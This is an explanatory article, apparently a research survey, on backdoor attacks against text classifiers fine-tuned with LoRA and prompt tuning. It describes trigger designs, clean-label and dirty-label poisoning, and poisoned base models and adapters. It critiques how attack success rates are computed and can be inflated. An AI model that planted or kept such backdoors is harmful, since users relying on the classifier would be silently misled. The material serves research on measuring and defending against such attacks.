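# Backdoor attack success rates in parameter-efficient fine-tuning of text classifiers

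## Backdoors, text classifiers and parameter-efficient fine-tuning

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a learned link between a trigger, which is a feature an attacker can add to an input, and a target label that the attacker chooses. The model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger. A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review. Developers usually build one by fine-tuning a large pre-trained language model, which means training it further on labelled examples. Because these models have grown so large, many developers now train only a small set of parameters and leave most or all of the original ones unchanged. These methods are called parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT).

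Researchers judge a backdoor mainly by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target label. Papers often report rates near 100% under PEFT. The meaning of such a rate depends on what the attacker controlled and which parameters the user's training could change.

### One review, with and without the trigger

Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, attacked a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. Their target label was positive, and one of their triggers was the sentence "I watched this 3D movie last weekend". The backdoored classifier correctly labels a review negative if it complains about a dull plot and even worse dubbing. Adding the trigger sentence anywhere in that review changes the label to positive, although the sentence expresses no opinion of the film.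 Adding it to a favourable review has no visible effect, since the label would have been positive anyway.

Let F be a clean classifier, F′ the backdoored one, t the target label, and x + v the text x with the trigger v inserted. The attacker wants F′(x + v) = t for any x, and F′(x) = F(x) for text without the trigger. The second condition keeps the backdoor hidden. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which introduced the attack with images, describes a user who tests a delivered model on held-out examples and accepts it if its accuracy is high enough. These examples don't contain the trigger, so a backdoored model can pass.

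Gu and colleagues explain how one network can both classify inputs and respond to a trigger by first describing two networks side by side. One classifies the input, the other checks only for the trigger, and a final layer lets the second network's output override the first's. An attacker normally cannot add a second network, because the user fixes the model's design, but training on suitable examples can produce the same behaviour in the ordinary network by changing only its weights.

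A clean classifier may well make an ordinary error, such as mislabeling a sarcastic review, but nobody planted that error or can trigger it at will in other reviews. An adversarial input is closer to a backdoor because someone alters a text to get a wrong label. The attacker changes only the text, after training, and exploits a weakness that the model has by accident. Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as bugs in non-malicious models, whereas a backdoor requires someone to tamper with the model or its training beforehand.

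Backdoors and universal perturbations can look alike from the outside. Universal perturbations are single alterations that mislead honestly trained image classifiers on many different pictures, so the fact that one added phrase works on many reviews does not prove that a backdoor exists. Under the definition in *BadNets*, a backdoored model gives different outputs on triggered inputs from those of an honestly trained model. If a clean classifier makes the same mistake on the same text, the backdoor did not cause it.

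### Rare words, fixed sentences and sentence structures

Three triggers recur in the experiments on text.

BadNet inserts a rare token as its trigger. Tokens are the words or word fragments into which a language model splits its input. Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, used "mn", which rarely appears in ordinary prose. The name comes from the image paper, where the trigger could be a sticker on a stop sign.

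InSent, which Dai and Chen introduced, inserts a fixed sentence. Zhao and colleagues used a shortened version of Dai and Chen's sentence about a 3D movie.

SynAttack uses a sentence structure as its trigger instead of fixed words. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes the usual structure as a subordinate clause, a comma, a noun phrase as subject, a verb phrase as predicate and a full stop. The attacker runs the text through a paraphrasing model that imposes this structure and tries to preserve the meaning. For example, "The plot was dull" might become "When you follow it, the plot is dull." Such sentences appear occasionally in genuine reviews, far more often than the trigger word "mn" does.

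Papers use attack names inconsistently. *Fewer is More* (Hong and Wang, 2023) calls the fixed-sentence attack AddSent and the structural attack SynBkd. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) calls the structural attack HiddenKiller and uses AddSent to mean a four-word phrase selected by a program. Its BadNet tokens are also selected automatically, so two results reported for BadNet may involve different tokens.

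### Clean labels and dirty labels

A model acquires a backdoor from training examples that contain the trigger. The poisoning rate is the fraction of the training data made up of these examples. The attacker also has to decide whether to change their labels.

Dirty-label poisoning changes the labels of the poisoned examples. Dai and Chen inserted a trigger sentence into negative reviews and relabelled the reviews as positive. Everything else in such a review points to a negative label, so training pushes the model to treat the trigger as decisive. Clean-label poisoning keeps the correct labels. The attacker inserts the trigger only into reviews that are already positive, so during training it always appears alongside positive text.

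Clean-label backdoors are harder to train into a classifier because the rest of a positive review already accounts for its label. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) surveys work on images in which attackers compensate by distorting pictures of the target class towards other classes before adding the trigger. The distortion makes the pictures harder to learn from their ordinary features, so the trigger is easier to learn by comparison.

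Dirty labels also have drawbacks. According to the same survey, they require access to the labelling process, and a person who inspects the data is likely to notice them. A reader needs no knowledge of backdoors to see that a scathing review marked "positive" is mislabelled. *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2021) generates correctly labelled examples for an attack that also needs no external trigger.

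A trigger can be used with either clean or dirty labels. Zhao and colleagues implemented BadNet, InSent and SynAttack with clean labels, while *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* uses the same kinds of trigger with dirty labels. The latter paper poisons 10% of the examples outside the target class, which is 5% of the whole training set if there are two classes of equal size. Poisoning rates from different papers are therefore comparable only when they use the same denominator.

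### Which parameters each method trains

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, which are numbers held mostly in large matrices. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights, so each task produces a new model as large as the original. Training also needs a lot of memory, because the computer must store extra quantities for each weight it updates. PEFT methods avoid these problems in different ways.

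Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation, which freezes a weight matrix W and learns a correction to it:

W′ = W + sBA, where s = α/r

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so the product BA has the same shape as W. The rank r is a small number that the developer chooses, and α is a constant. Dividing by r reduces the need to readjust other training settings when r changes.

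LoRA trains only A and B, which together hold r(d + k) parameters, while the full matrix holds dk. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses d = k = 4,096 and r = 8 as example sizes. With these sizes, LoRA trains 8 × 8,192 = 65,536 parameters, and full fine-tuning trains 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million, which is 256 times as many.

The correction BA has few trained parameters but can change every entry of W. It cannot change each entry independently, because every column of BA is a linear combination of the same r columns of B. Hu and colleagues initialize B to zero, so BA is zero and the adapted model starts as an exact copy of the base model, including any backdoor the base model contains. After training, the developer can store A and B separately or add sBA to W, and the merged model runs exactly as fast as a fully fine-tuned one.

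The size of the update depends on both the rank and the choice of matrices, since a developer can apply LoRA to any of a model's matrices. Hu and colleagues applied it only to the attention matrices, which relate tokens to one another, and kept the rest of the network frozen.

Prompt tuning trains only extra vectors added to the model's input and leaves every matrix unchanged. A language model first converts each token of text into an embedding, which is a vector of numbers. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) placed these extra vectors before the embeddings of the text. The trained vectors act like a written instruction but need not correspond to any words. The number of trained parameters is the number of prompt vectors times the length of one embedding. For a model with 11 billion parameters, five vectors of 4,096 numbers make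 20,480 trained parameters.

P-tuning v1, from *GPT Understands, Too* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), also trains vectors at the input, and can place them before and after the text. A small auxiliary network produces the vectors during training, after which the developer keeps the vectors and discards the network. Liu and colleagues froze the language model in their tests of factual recall, but in their language-understanding tests they trained the model's weights along with the prompts, which is not PEFT in the strict sense. Zhao and colleagues count P-tuning v1 among the methods that optimise only a limited set of parameters.

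*P-Tuning v2* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2021) added trainable vectors at every layer instead of only at the input, and trained a new classification head, the final layer that turns the model's internal representation into a label. This raises the trained share of the model's parameters from about 0.01% to between 0.1% and 3%, and the vectors in later layers influence the output more directly.

Each method produces a small set of weights, called an adapter, which people can share separately from the base model. ("Adapter" is also the name of one particular PEFT method, which inserts small extra layers into the network.) Hu and colleagues reduced the file for one task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

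### Three attack situations

A backdoor can enter a PEFT-adapted classifier through the base model, the training data, or an adapter. Papers often discuss all three together, though the attacker has different capabilities in each case.

| Situation | Who the attacker is | What the attacker controls | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned base model, clean data | The supplier of the pre-trained model | The base model's weights | Downloads the model and fine-tunes it on clean examples |
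| Clean base model, poisoned data | Someone with access to the training data | Part of the examples and, in dirty-label poisoning, their labels | Fine-tunes an honest model without noticing the altered examples |
| Backdoored adapter | The publisher of the adapter | The adapter's weights | Attaches the adapter to an honest base model, with or without further training |

An attack through the base model is called weight poisoning, after *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020). The attacker plants the backdoor before the user trains the model, and the experiment tests whether the user's clean training removes it. The result depends heavily on how well the attacker can predict that training. Zhao and colleagues distinguish an attacker with full data knowledge, who has the user's dataset and training details, from one with full task knowledge, who knows only the task and has to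 poison the model with a substitute dataset. For SST-2, a standard dataset of film reviews, they used IMDB reviews as the substitute. Hong and Wang assume an attacker who knows both the task and the user's PEFT method, and simulates the later adaptation while planting the backdoor.

When an attacker poisons only the training data, the frozen weights are clean, so any backdoor must be in the parameters the user trains. Dai and Chen's attacker can alter some of the training examples but cannot interfere with the training process or edit the finished model. They mention a malicious insider who contaminates a trusted source of data. Training only a small number of parameters might hinder this attack, but it might help an attacker who has poisoned the base model, because the user has fewer parameters with which to overwrite the backdoor.

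The adapter route has grown as sharing adapters has become more common. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes that a growing number of ready-made LoRA modules are publicly available. If someone uses a downloaded module unchanged, no later training can weaken a backdoor in it. Other users train the module further. Hong and Wang mention a 2023 attack by Naibin Gu and colleagues in which the attacker releases poisoned PEFT weights and the user continues training from them.

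These attacks are easy to confuse because poisoned data can play a part in all of them. An attacker who wants to plant a backdoor in a base model or an adapter will usually train it on triggered examples first. Training a LoRA adapter on poisoned reviews can even be the same computation whether a paper presents it as data poisoning, where an unsuspecting user runs the training, or as making a malicious adapter, where the attacker does.

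Some papers, including one by Zhao and colleagues, report that PEFT preserves backdoors that full fine-tuning would weaken, while others report that PEFT resists backdoors.

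## How attack success rate is calculated and what can distort it

Papers on both sides of this disagreement measure backdoors by attack success rate (ASR), but they don't all describe the calculation in the same way. The standard test uses labelled examples that the model did not see in training. The researcher removes every example whose true label is the target label, adds the trigger to the rest, and runs the backdoored model on the altered texts. ASR is the fraction of those texts for which the model predicts the target label.

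Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, print the calculation as a formula. Let D be the set of test items whose true label is not the target label t, |D| the number of items in it, g(x) the text x with the trigger, and F′, as before, the backdoored model. Then

ASR = (number of items x in D with F′(g(x)) = t) / |D|

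If there are only two labels, every wrong answer on a triggered item from the non-target class is the target label, so ASR equals the model's error rate on those items. Anything that causes an error, including a clumsy paraphrase, therefore counts as a success. With more labels, a triggered item that the model assigns to a third label counts as a failure. A model that guessed at random on garbled text would have an ASR of 50% with two labels and 25% with four.

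### The definitions papers print

*BITE* (Gupta, Yan and Ren, 2022) calculates ASR only on instances whose true label is not the target, as Kirci and Gursoy do. Other definitions are looser. *BadNL* (Chen, Salem and colleagues, 2020) averages over all "backdoor samples", and its formula does not exclude samples that already had the target label. Zhao and colleagues describe ASR only as the success rate "on the poisoned test set", which does not specify what that set contains.

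Zhao and colleagues evidently left out the target class when they calculated ASR on the film-review dataset SST-2. They tested a defence that translates inputs into German and back, and reported ASRs of 16.17% and 22.00% for two models based on BERT, a pre-trained language model widely used for classification. These percentages match 147 and 200 out of 909 items, which is the half of the test set outside the target class. No whole number out of the full 1,821 items gives either percentage.

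A version that calculates ASR separately for each class comes from Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*. Their attacker plants the backdoor during pre-training, without knowing what task the user will choose, by tying each trigger to a fixed internal representation. Which label that representation leads to depends on the classification layer that the user trains later. The researchers therefore first give the finished model the trigger alone and note the label it predicts. They then insert the trigger into items that don't have that label. For each class c,

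ASR for c = (items misclassified as c) / (items that do not belong to c)

One study used six rare tokens as triggers and fine-tuned each model five times with different random seeds, which are the starting values for the random choices in training. It reports the best attack success rate (ASR) for each label. This figure shows whether an attacker with several triggers can find one that works for a given label, but it will usually be higher than the ASR a typical run gives for a single trigger chosen in advance.

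### A worked example

Suppose a test set has 1,000 reviews, of which 500 already have the target label, positive. The attacker adds the trigger to the 500 negative reviews, and the backdoored model labels 400 of them positive. The attack success rate is 400/500, or 80%.

Now suppose the researcher adds the trigger to all 1,000 reviews and counts every positive prediction. The model labels 490 of the positive reviews correctly, so the measured rate rises from 400/500, or 80%, to (400 + 490)/1,000, or 89%, although the backdoor is no stronger. An unpoisoned model that also labels 490 positive reviews correctly and mislabels 30 negative ones would score (490 + 30)/1,000, or 52%, on this test, compared with 30/500, or 6%, under the standard formula.

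In general, if q is the share of the test set that belongs to the target class and R is the share of those items that the model still labels correctly when they contain the trigger, the inflated figure is

(1 − q) × ASR + q × R

The inflation grows with q. If 70% of the items had the target label, an ASR of 80% would appear as about 93%.

### Why clean accuracy belongs beside it

A model that labels every text "negative" has an ASR of 100% for that target label, even though it has no backdoor. Its clean accuracy shows that it is useless as a classifier, so papers report both figures. Clean accuracy is also insufficient by itself. When Zhao and colleagues fully fine-tuned BERT on SST-2, it was 92.99% without a backdoor and 93.06% with a rare-word backdoor, so the backdoor could not be detected from clean accuracy alone.

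Zhao and colleagues also report a case where ASR alone would mislead. They tested a defence that rewrites each input into a fixed sentence structure, using CoLA, a dataset of English sentences labelled as grammatically acceptable or unacceptable. With this defence, a prompt-tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA had an ASR of 99.72% and a clean accuracy of 33.65%. The target label was "unacceptable". A model that called every sentence unacceptable would get about 31% of the test sentences right, so the prompt-tuned model was probably giving nearly every input the target label, with or without the trigger.

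Accuracy can mislead when one class is much larger than the other. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018), who introduced CoLA in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, point out that accuracy favours classifiers biased towards the majority class. They use the Matthews correlation coefficient instead, which averages zero for predictions unrelated to the true labels, however unequal the classes. Zhao and colleagues report plain accuracy for CoLA. One of their models without a backdoor, RoBERTa with prompt tuning, scored 69.19%, while labelling every sentence acceptable would score 69.1%. Matching that accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a backdoored model still classifies sentences properly. Zhang and colleagues switched to macro F1, which gives each class equal weight, for their two unbalanced text datasets.

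Chen and colleagues compare the backdoored model with a reference model that has no backdoor and measure how often the two give the same label on clean text. This catches changes that accuracy can miss. If a backdoor causes 20 new errors and corrects 20 old ones, accuracy stays the same but agreement falls.

### What a clean model does with the same text

In the worked example, the unpoisoned model labelled 6% of the negative reviews positive. An ASR of 80% has to be compared with this clean-model baseline. When the trigger is an inserted rare word, the baseline is usually close to the model's ordinary error rate, but triggers that rewrite the whole text can raise the baseline a great deal.

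Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) measured this directly in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*. For each attack, they trained one model on clean data and another on partly poisoned data, then ran both on the same triggered test set. Besides BadNet and SynAttack, they tested a style attack, in which a program rewrites the text in the style of the Bible, Shakespeare, poetry or song lyrics, and that style is the trigger. The table shows some of their results for BERT, in percent. OLID is a dataset of offensive language, HateSpeech contains forum posts, and AG News contains news articles sorted by topic.

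| Trigger | Dataset | ASR, clean model | ASR, backdoored model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word (BadNet) | SST-2 | 8.92 | 100 | 91.08 |
| Sentence structure (SynAttack) | SST-2 | 25.46 | 98.18 | 72.72 |
| Sentence structure (SynAttack) | OLID | 3.76 | 99.19 | 95.43 |
| Sentence structure (SynAttack) | AG News | 6.02 | 94.09 | 88.07 |
| Biblical style | SST-2 | 79.98 | 94.70 | 14.72 |
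| Biblical style | AG News | 83.27 | 97.64 | 14.37 |
| Biblical style | HateSpeech | 89.55 | 90.67 | 1.12 |

Most of the style attack's ASR does not come from a backdoor. On HateSpeech, the backdoored model's ASR barely differs from the clean one's. For the structural attack, a clean BERT's errors account for about a quarter of the ASR on SST-2 and well under a tenth on the other two datasets, although a clean LSTM, an older type of network, misclassified 47.59% of the rewritten SST-2 sentences. Shen and colleagues conclude that "stealthy" attacks in general owe their high ASR mainly to causes other than the backdoor, but their results support this for the style attack and not for the structural one.

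They propose two causes. The rewritten text may be so unlike the training data that the model makes ordinary mistakes on it. They classed 21.1% of the poetry-style SST-2 test items as out of distribution using perplexity, a score of how improbable a text is under a language model. The rewriting may also change the text's meaning so that the target label becomes correct. They searched for such cases with a tool that detects mislabelled data and then read the candidates themselves. Both checks used SST-2, and neither explains why a clean AG News model assigns 83% of restyled articles to one particular topic, when ordinary errors would be spread over three wrong topics.

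To correct for the baseline, Shen and colleagues propose the attack success rate difference (ASRD):

ASRD = |ASR of the poisoned model − ASR of the clean model|

Both models must be tested on the same triggered items. In the worked example, ASRD is 80 − 6 = 74 percentage points.

The subtraction is a clear improvement over ASR alone, but the highest possible score depends on the clean model. If a clean model already assigns 80% of the items to the target label, no backdoor can score more than 20. The biblical style attack on SST-2 has an ASRD of only 14.72, but the clean model left 20.02% of the items for a backdoor to change. If the poisoned model kept all the clean model's errors, the backdoor changed about 74% of those items. Because ASRD is an absolute value, a poisoned model that had a lower ASR than the clean one would also get a positive score. A researcher can avoid both problems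 by comparing the models item by item and counting the texts that only the poisoned model assigns to the target label.

The clean model also has to match the poisoned one in everything except the backdoor. If a user adapts a poisoned base model with LoRA, the right comparison is an unpoisoned copy of the same base model, adapted with LoRA on the same data. Zhao and colleagues trained such unpoisoned models and report their clean accuracy, but not their ASR. This omission probably makes little difference for the trigger word "mn" on film reviews, but it could matter a lot for SynAttack, since Shen and colleagues' baseline of 25% came from the same kind of trigger on the same dataset.

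Someone has to read the texts to tell whether a trigger has changed their meaning. A baseline can't show this, because a clean model's prediction may stay the same even when the meaning changes. Chen and colleagues give the example of adding one letter to "not" to make "knot", which can reverse the meaning of a sentence. They asked people to judge how similar the original and triggered texts were. Gupta and colleagues assess whether altered texts keep their original label, which they call label consistency.

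### Text that resembles the trigger

A backdoor may respond to more than its trigger. A model trained on Dai and Chen's trigger sentence, "I watched this 3D movie last weekend", may learn to react to the whole sentence, to "3D movie", or to any mention of last weekend. All three versions could have an ASR of 100%, but the last two would also give the target label to clean reviews that contain those phrases, which is called false activation.

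Researchers can also apply the ASR formula to a near-trigger, such as part of the trigger sentence or the same sentence with one word changed. This measures the share of non-target items that the near-trigger moves to the target label, and it needs a clean-model baseline for the same reason that ASR does. For a structural trigger, a good control is a different structure imposed by the same paraphrasing program. If that also moves items to the target label, the model has probably learned to recognise the program's awkward English.

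Clean accuracy reveals false activation only when near-triggers are common in the test set. The triggers in *BITE* are ordinary words such as "just", "really" and "even", which the attacker makes more frequent in texts of the target class. Because these words are common, a model that reacted too readily to one of them would mislabel many clean texts. But very few SST-2 sentences mention watching a 3D movie, so a model could mislabel all of them without a visible loss of accuracy.

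*Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* reports a measure of false activation, FTR, alongside ASR. Its attack merges a poisoned adapter with a clean one and, in tests on six LoRA models, reduces FTR by 50–70% compared with earlier methods. This relative reduction can't be interpreted without the starting level. A 60% cut could take FTR from 80% to 32%, a rate users would soon notice, or from 5% to 2%.

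### The benchmark datasets

The same attack can have quite different ASRs on different datasets, partly for reasons that have nothing to do with the model's resistance.

| Dataset | Task | Labels | Test items | What to watch for in ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment of sentences from film reviews | 2 | 1,821 | Roughly equal classes, so about 910 items count for either target |
| CR | Sentiment of customer reviews | 2 | 775 as used by Zhao and colleagues | Only 481 items count with their target label |
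| CoLA | Grammatical acceptability | 2 | 1,043 with public labels | The trigger may make the target label correct |
| AG News | Topic of news articles | 4 | 7,600 | Errors can go to labels other than the target |
| OLID | Offensive language | 2 | 860 | Unequal classes, so the baseline depends on the target |
| HateSpeech | Hate speech in forum posts | 2 | 2,000 | Very high baseline for style triggers |
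| Enron | Spam in email | 2 | 6,000 | Clean models make few errors |
| IMDB | Sentiment of whole film reviews | 2 | 25,000 | An inserted word is a tiny part of the text |
| TREC | Type of question | 6 | 500 | Short texts and few test items |

The test sizes for CR and CoLA can be calculated from the percentages that Zhao and colleagues report, just as the SST-2 test size of 909 was.

Text length varies widely between datasets. Kirci and Gursoy give an average of 234 words for IMDB reviews and 19.3 for SST-2 sentences, and TREC questions average 10.2. Adding "I watched this 3D movie" to a TREC question of average length lengthens it by about half. The sentence also fits into a film review but looks strange in a review of a camera. Zhao and colleagues used it on SST-2, CR and CoLA.

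The choice of target label can change the baseline success rate severalfold. Zhang and colleagues tested a comparison method that searches for tokens that mislead a model with no backdoor. With BERT on OLID, it caused 30.4% of toxic texts to be classified as harmless, but only 8.5% of harmless texts to be classified as toxic. An attack on OLID that targets the "harmless" label therefore has a considerable advantage over one that targets "toxic".

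Researchers use the name SST-2 for training sets of different sizes. Gupta and colleagues list 6,920 training examples and Zhang and colleagues list 67,349, with the same 1,821 test items. Poisoning 1% of the training data means altering about 69 examples in the first case and about 673 in the second, so equal poisoning rates on "SST-2" are hard to compare.

SST-5, which Chen and colleagues used, sorts film reviews into five grades from strongly negative to strongly positive. If the target is "strongly positive", getting a positive review classified as strongly positive adds as much to the ASR as getting a strongly negative review classified that way.

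### CoLA and the label "unacceptable"

A problem with CoLA could affect a third of Zhao and colleagues' main results. CoLA labels unacceptable sentences 0 and acceptable ones 1, according to the documentation released with the data, *The Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018). Zhao and colleagues set the target label to 0, so their attack succeeds when the model classifies a triggered sentence as unacceptable. But the triggers they insert tend to make sentences unacceptable anyway.

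CoLA labels "They can sing." as acceptable. With the trigger word, it might become "They can mn sing." Most English speakers would reject that, so a model that rejects it is arguably right. Inserting "I watched this 3D movie" into the middle of a sentence makes it similarly unacceptable.

Zhao and colleagues could have reversed the coding, but their figures indicate that they didn't. Their CoLA percentages for defended models fit fractions with a denominator of 721. That is 69% of the 1,043 test sentences, close to the 70.5% of sentences in the whole corpus that are acceptable. So the sentences whose predicted labels they tried to change were the acceptable ones. Zhao and colleagues don't report that the trigger then makes the target label correct; this is inferred from the coding and the choice of target.

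Warstadt and colleagues excluded sentences from CoLA that were unacceptable only because they contained nonexistent words, since many models could not judge words outside their vocabulary. CoLA therefore has no label for "They can mn sing", and training on it doesn't directly teach a model how to treat made-up words. But some of its unacceptable sentences contain an extra word, and a model could learn from these to reject "mn" as well.

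Zhao and colleagues fully fine-tuned poisoned BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA models on clean data. On SST-2 this reduced the ASR of the inserted word and the inserted sentence to between 9% and 78%, but on CoLA their ASR stayed between 98% and 100% for all three models. The ASR of SynAttack, which inserts no foreign material, fell to between 24% and 61% on CoLA. One would expect this pattern if clean training taught the models grammar and they then correctly rejected inputs that the triggers had made ungrammatical. The pattern doesn't prove this, because the attackers in these experiments had planted the CoLA backdoors using film reviews as a substitute dataset, and backdoors from such a different task may be harder to overwrite.

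Running a model without the backdoor on the triggered CoLA sentences would largely show how much of the attack success rate (ASR) comes from the backdoor. If that model classified 95% of them as unacceptable, the backdoor would account for only 5 percentage points of a 100% ASR. Using "acceptable" as the target label would be a stricter test, because the backdoored model would have to classify a sentence as acceptable after the trigger had made it worse.

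CoLA's labels are also uncertain. Warstadt and colleagues had five linguistics PhD students judge 200 of the sentences, and their majority judgment differed from the official label for 13%. Many readers would find some of the "acceptable" sentences in the ASR calculation unacceptable even without a trigger.

### How precise a rate of 100% is

Even when the items and labels are sound, a test set is only a sample of the texts an attacker might use. If the backdoor fails on a fraction f of all such texts, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent test items is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for f gives the largest failure rate reasonably compatible with a perfect score, which is close to 3/n for large n.

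An ASR of 100% is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3% on the 909 non-target items in SST-2, and up to about 0.6% on the 481 in CR. The uncertainty is larger for an ASR of 80%, which has a margin of about 2.6 percentage points either way on SST-2. The difference between 99.3% and 99.8% on SST-2 is four or five reviews and may well be due to chance.

These margins apply to one trained model. Training again with a different random seed produces different weights and can change the ASR. Zhang and colleagues found that a trigger's success rate and the label it led to varied between their five fine-tuning runs, though the rate was usually close to 100%. Adding test items doesn't reduce this variation, and measuring it requires multiple training runs.

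The same calculation gives much looser limits when applied to runs. If three out of three runs succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63% (n = 3), and with five out of five it could be as high as 45%. Researchers can reasonably assume more stability than this, because runs of the same method tend to be similar, but they need evidence for that assumption.

It is often unclear how many runs a published ASR represents. Zhao and colleagues report an ASR of 77.63% for a fully fine-tuned BERT on SST-2. No whole number out of 909 gives that percentage, but 2,117 out of 2,727 (three times 909) does, which suggests an average over three runs. Their figures for LLaMA on the same task, such as 14.19%, or 129 out of 909, fit a single run. If this reading is right, the LLaMA results don't show how much ASR varies between runs.

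Reporting only the best of several runs also inflates ASR. If ASR averaged 80% across runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of five runs would average about 92%. Using ASR to choose which version of a model to test can have the same effect. Gupta and colleagues avoid this by selecting the version with the best accuracy on clean development data, as an unsuspecting user would.

### When the model writes its answer

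An ordinary classifier must choose one of a fixed set of labels, but a generative language model produces text, which the researcher has to convert into a label before calculating the attack success rate.

One way to get a label from a generative model is to compare the probabilities it gives to the words "positive" and "negative" and take the higher. This restricts the output to the listed labels, so the ASR formula applies unchanged. The other way is to let the model write freely and search its answer for a label. The model can then also write "mixed", give a long explanation or refuse, so even with two labels, the result for a triggered input may be neither an attack success nor a correct answer.

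Suppose the model receives 500 triggered negative reviews and outputs "positive" for 400, "negative" for 60 and something else for 40. ASR is 80% if the 40 stay in the denominator, or 87% (400/460) if the researcher discards them as invalid. Defences that reject suspicious inputs require a similar decision about what to count. The matching rule can matter just as much, because a search for "positive" also matches "not positive".

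Many generative models choose their words partly at random, so the same text may receive different labels on different attempts. The researcher can turn off the randomness or repeat each test and average the results. The clean-model baseline needs the same prompt, matching rule and settings, because otherwise part of the measured difference between the two models will come from how they were tested.

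## Experiments that fine-tune an already poisoned model on clean data

A user who downloads a backdoored model and fine-tunes it on clean examples may remove the backdoor without knowing it was there. The clean examples don't contain the trigger, so they don't directly correct the model's response to it, but training on them changes weights that the backdoor depends on. Networks often lose part of what they learned before when they learn a new task, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. PEFT overwrites less of the original model, so more of the backdoor should survive.

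Zhao and colleagues tested this expectation. Their paper is a main source of the claim that attacks succeed nearly 100% of the time under PEFT.

### What the experiment measures

They used BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, which have a few hundred million parameters each, and three larger models with about 7 billion each: LLaMA, Vicuna and MPT. As the attacker, they first trained a backdoor into each model by full fine-tuning, using 800 to 1,500 clean-label poisoned examples. Then, as the user, they fine-tuned the poisoned model on clean data with one of several methods and measured the attack success rate (ASR).

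Every attack had an ASR above 95% before the user's training began, so the experiment measures how much of a working backdoor survives that training. An ASR of 99% after LoRA means that LoRA failed to undo the attack. It does not show whether LoRA would learn a backdoor from poisoned data.

The researchers tested both an attacker who had the user's own dataset and one who had only a substitute. IMDB replaced SST-2, MR (another set of film reviews) replaced CR (customer reviews), and SST-2 replaced CoLA. SST-2 is an odd substitute for CoLA because it is about sentiment, while CoLA is about grammar.

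Zhao and colleagues don't specify which dataset they used to measure the starting ASR. This matters when the attacker used a substitute dataset, because a backdoor that works on long IMDB reviews might already be weaker on short SST-2 sentences before the user fine-tunes the model. A low final ASR would then partly reflect poor transfer instead of forgetting.

The tuning methods differed in learning rate as well as in the number of trained parameters, so the experiments compare whole training setups. The learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, ranged from 0.00002 to 0.002 depending on the method. The researchers found that it affected ASR, while the number of prompt vectors made little difference, but they don't list the rate used for each result.

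### Results on SST-2

The table shows ASR in percent after clean fine-tuning on SST-2, for an attacker who had only IMDB reviews. There are no P-tuning v2 results for LLaMA.

| Model | Trigger | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prompt tuning | P-tuning v1 | P-tuning v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | BadNet | 77.63 | 99.70 | 98.78 | 99.30 | 98.31 |
| BERT | InSent | 68.24 | 100 | 99.78 | 99.26 | 95.85 |
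| BERT | SynAttack | 67.88 | 79.32 | 91.32 | 88.03 | 80.78 |
| RoBERTa | BadNet | 13.75 | 99.74 | 100 | 99.96 | 43.78 |
| RoBERTa | InSent | 9.35 | 87.09 | 97.76 | 98.64 | 66.30 |
| RoBERTa | SynAttack | 58.45 | 71.10 | 80.60 | 72.71 | 66.41 |
| LLaMA | BadNet | 33.66 | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |
| LLaMA | InSent | 14.19 | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |
| LLaMA | SynAttack | 47.19 | 70.85 | 95.05 | 87.02 | – |

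In every row, each PEFT method left a higher ASR than full fine-tuning did. The difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning is largest for RoBERTa with the rare word, where the ASR was 99.74% after LoRA and 13.75% after full fine-tuning. With the inserted sentence, full fine-tuning reduced RoBERTa's ASR to 9.35%. Shen and colleagues measured a similar ASR, 8.92%, for a clean BERT on SST-2 sentences with a rare word, so little of RoBERTa's backdoor was probably left. BERT, however, still had a serious backdoor after full fine-tuning, with an ASR of 77.63%.

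For RoBERTa with the rare-word backdoor, clean accuracy was nearly the same under both methods, at 95.42% after full fine-tuning and 95.71% after LoRA.

The structural trigger, SynAttack, was an exception to the near-100% ASRs under LoRA, with between 71% and 79% for all three models. Zhao and colleagues suggest that similar sentence structures occur in the clean training data, which could let the user's training weaken the link between the trigger and the target label. They also write that SynAttack has a relatively low ASR under all tuning methods, but their results for full fine-tuning contradict this. RoBERTa and LLaMA kept ASRs of 58.45% and 47.19% with SynAttack, well above their rates for the inserted triggers.

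Ordinary errors could account for part of this. If the 25.46% baseline that Shen and colleagues measured for this trigger applied here, the backdoor would contribute only about 45 to 54 percentage points of the LoRA results. This correction is rough because the baseline comes from other models and may involve another target label.

P-tuning v2 is the other exception. Averaged over the three triggers, RoBERTa kept an ASR of 58.83% with P-tuning v2 and 90.43% with P-tuning v1. The researchers attribute the difference to the larger number of parameters that P-tuning v2 trains. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why BERT's rare-word backdoor kept nearly the same ASR with both methods (98.31% and 99.30%).

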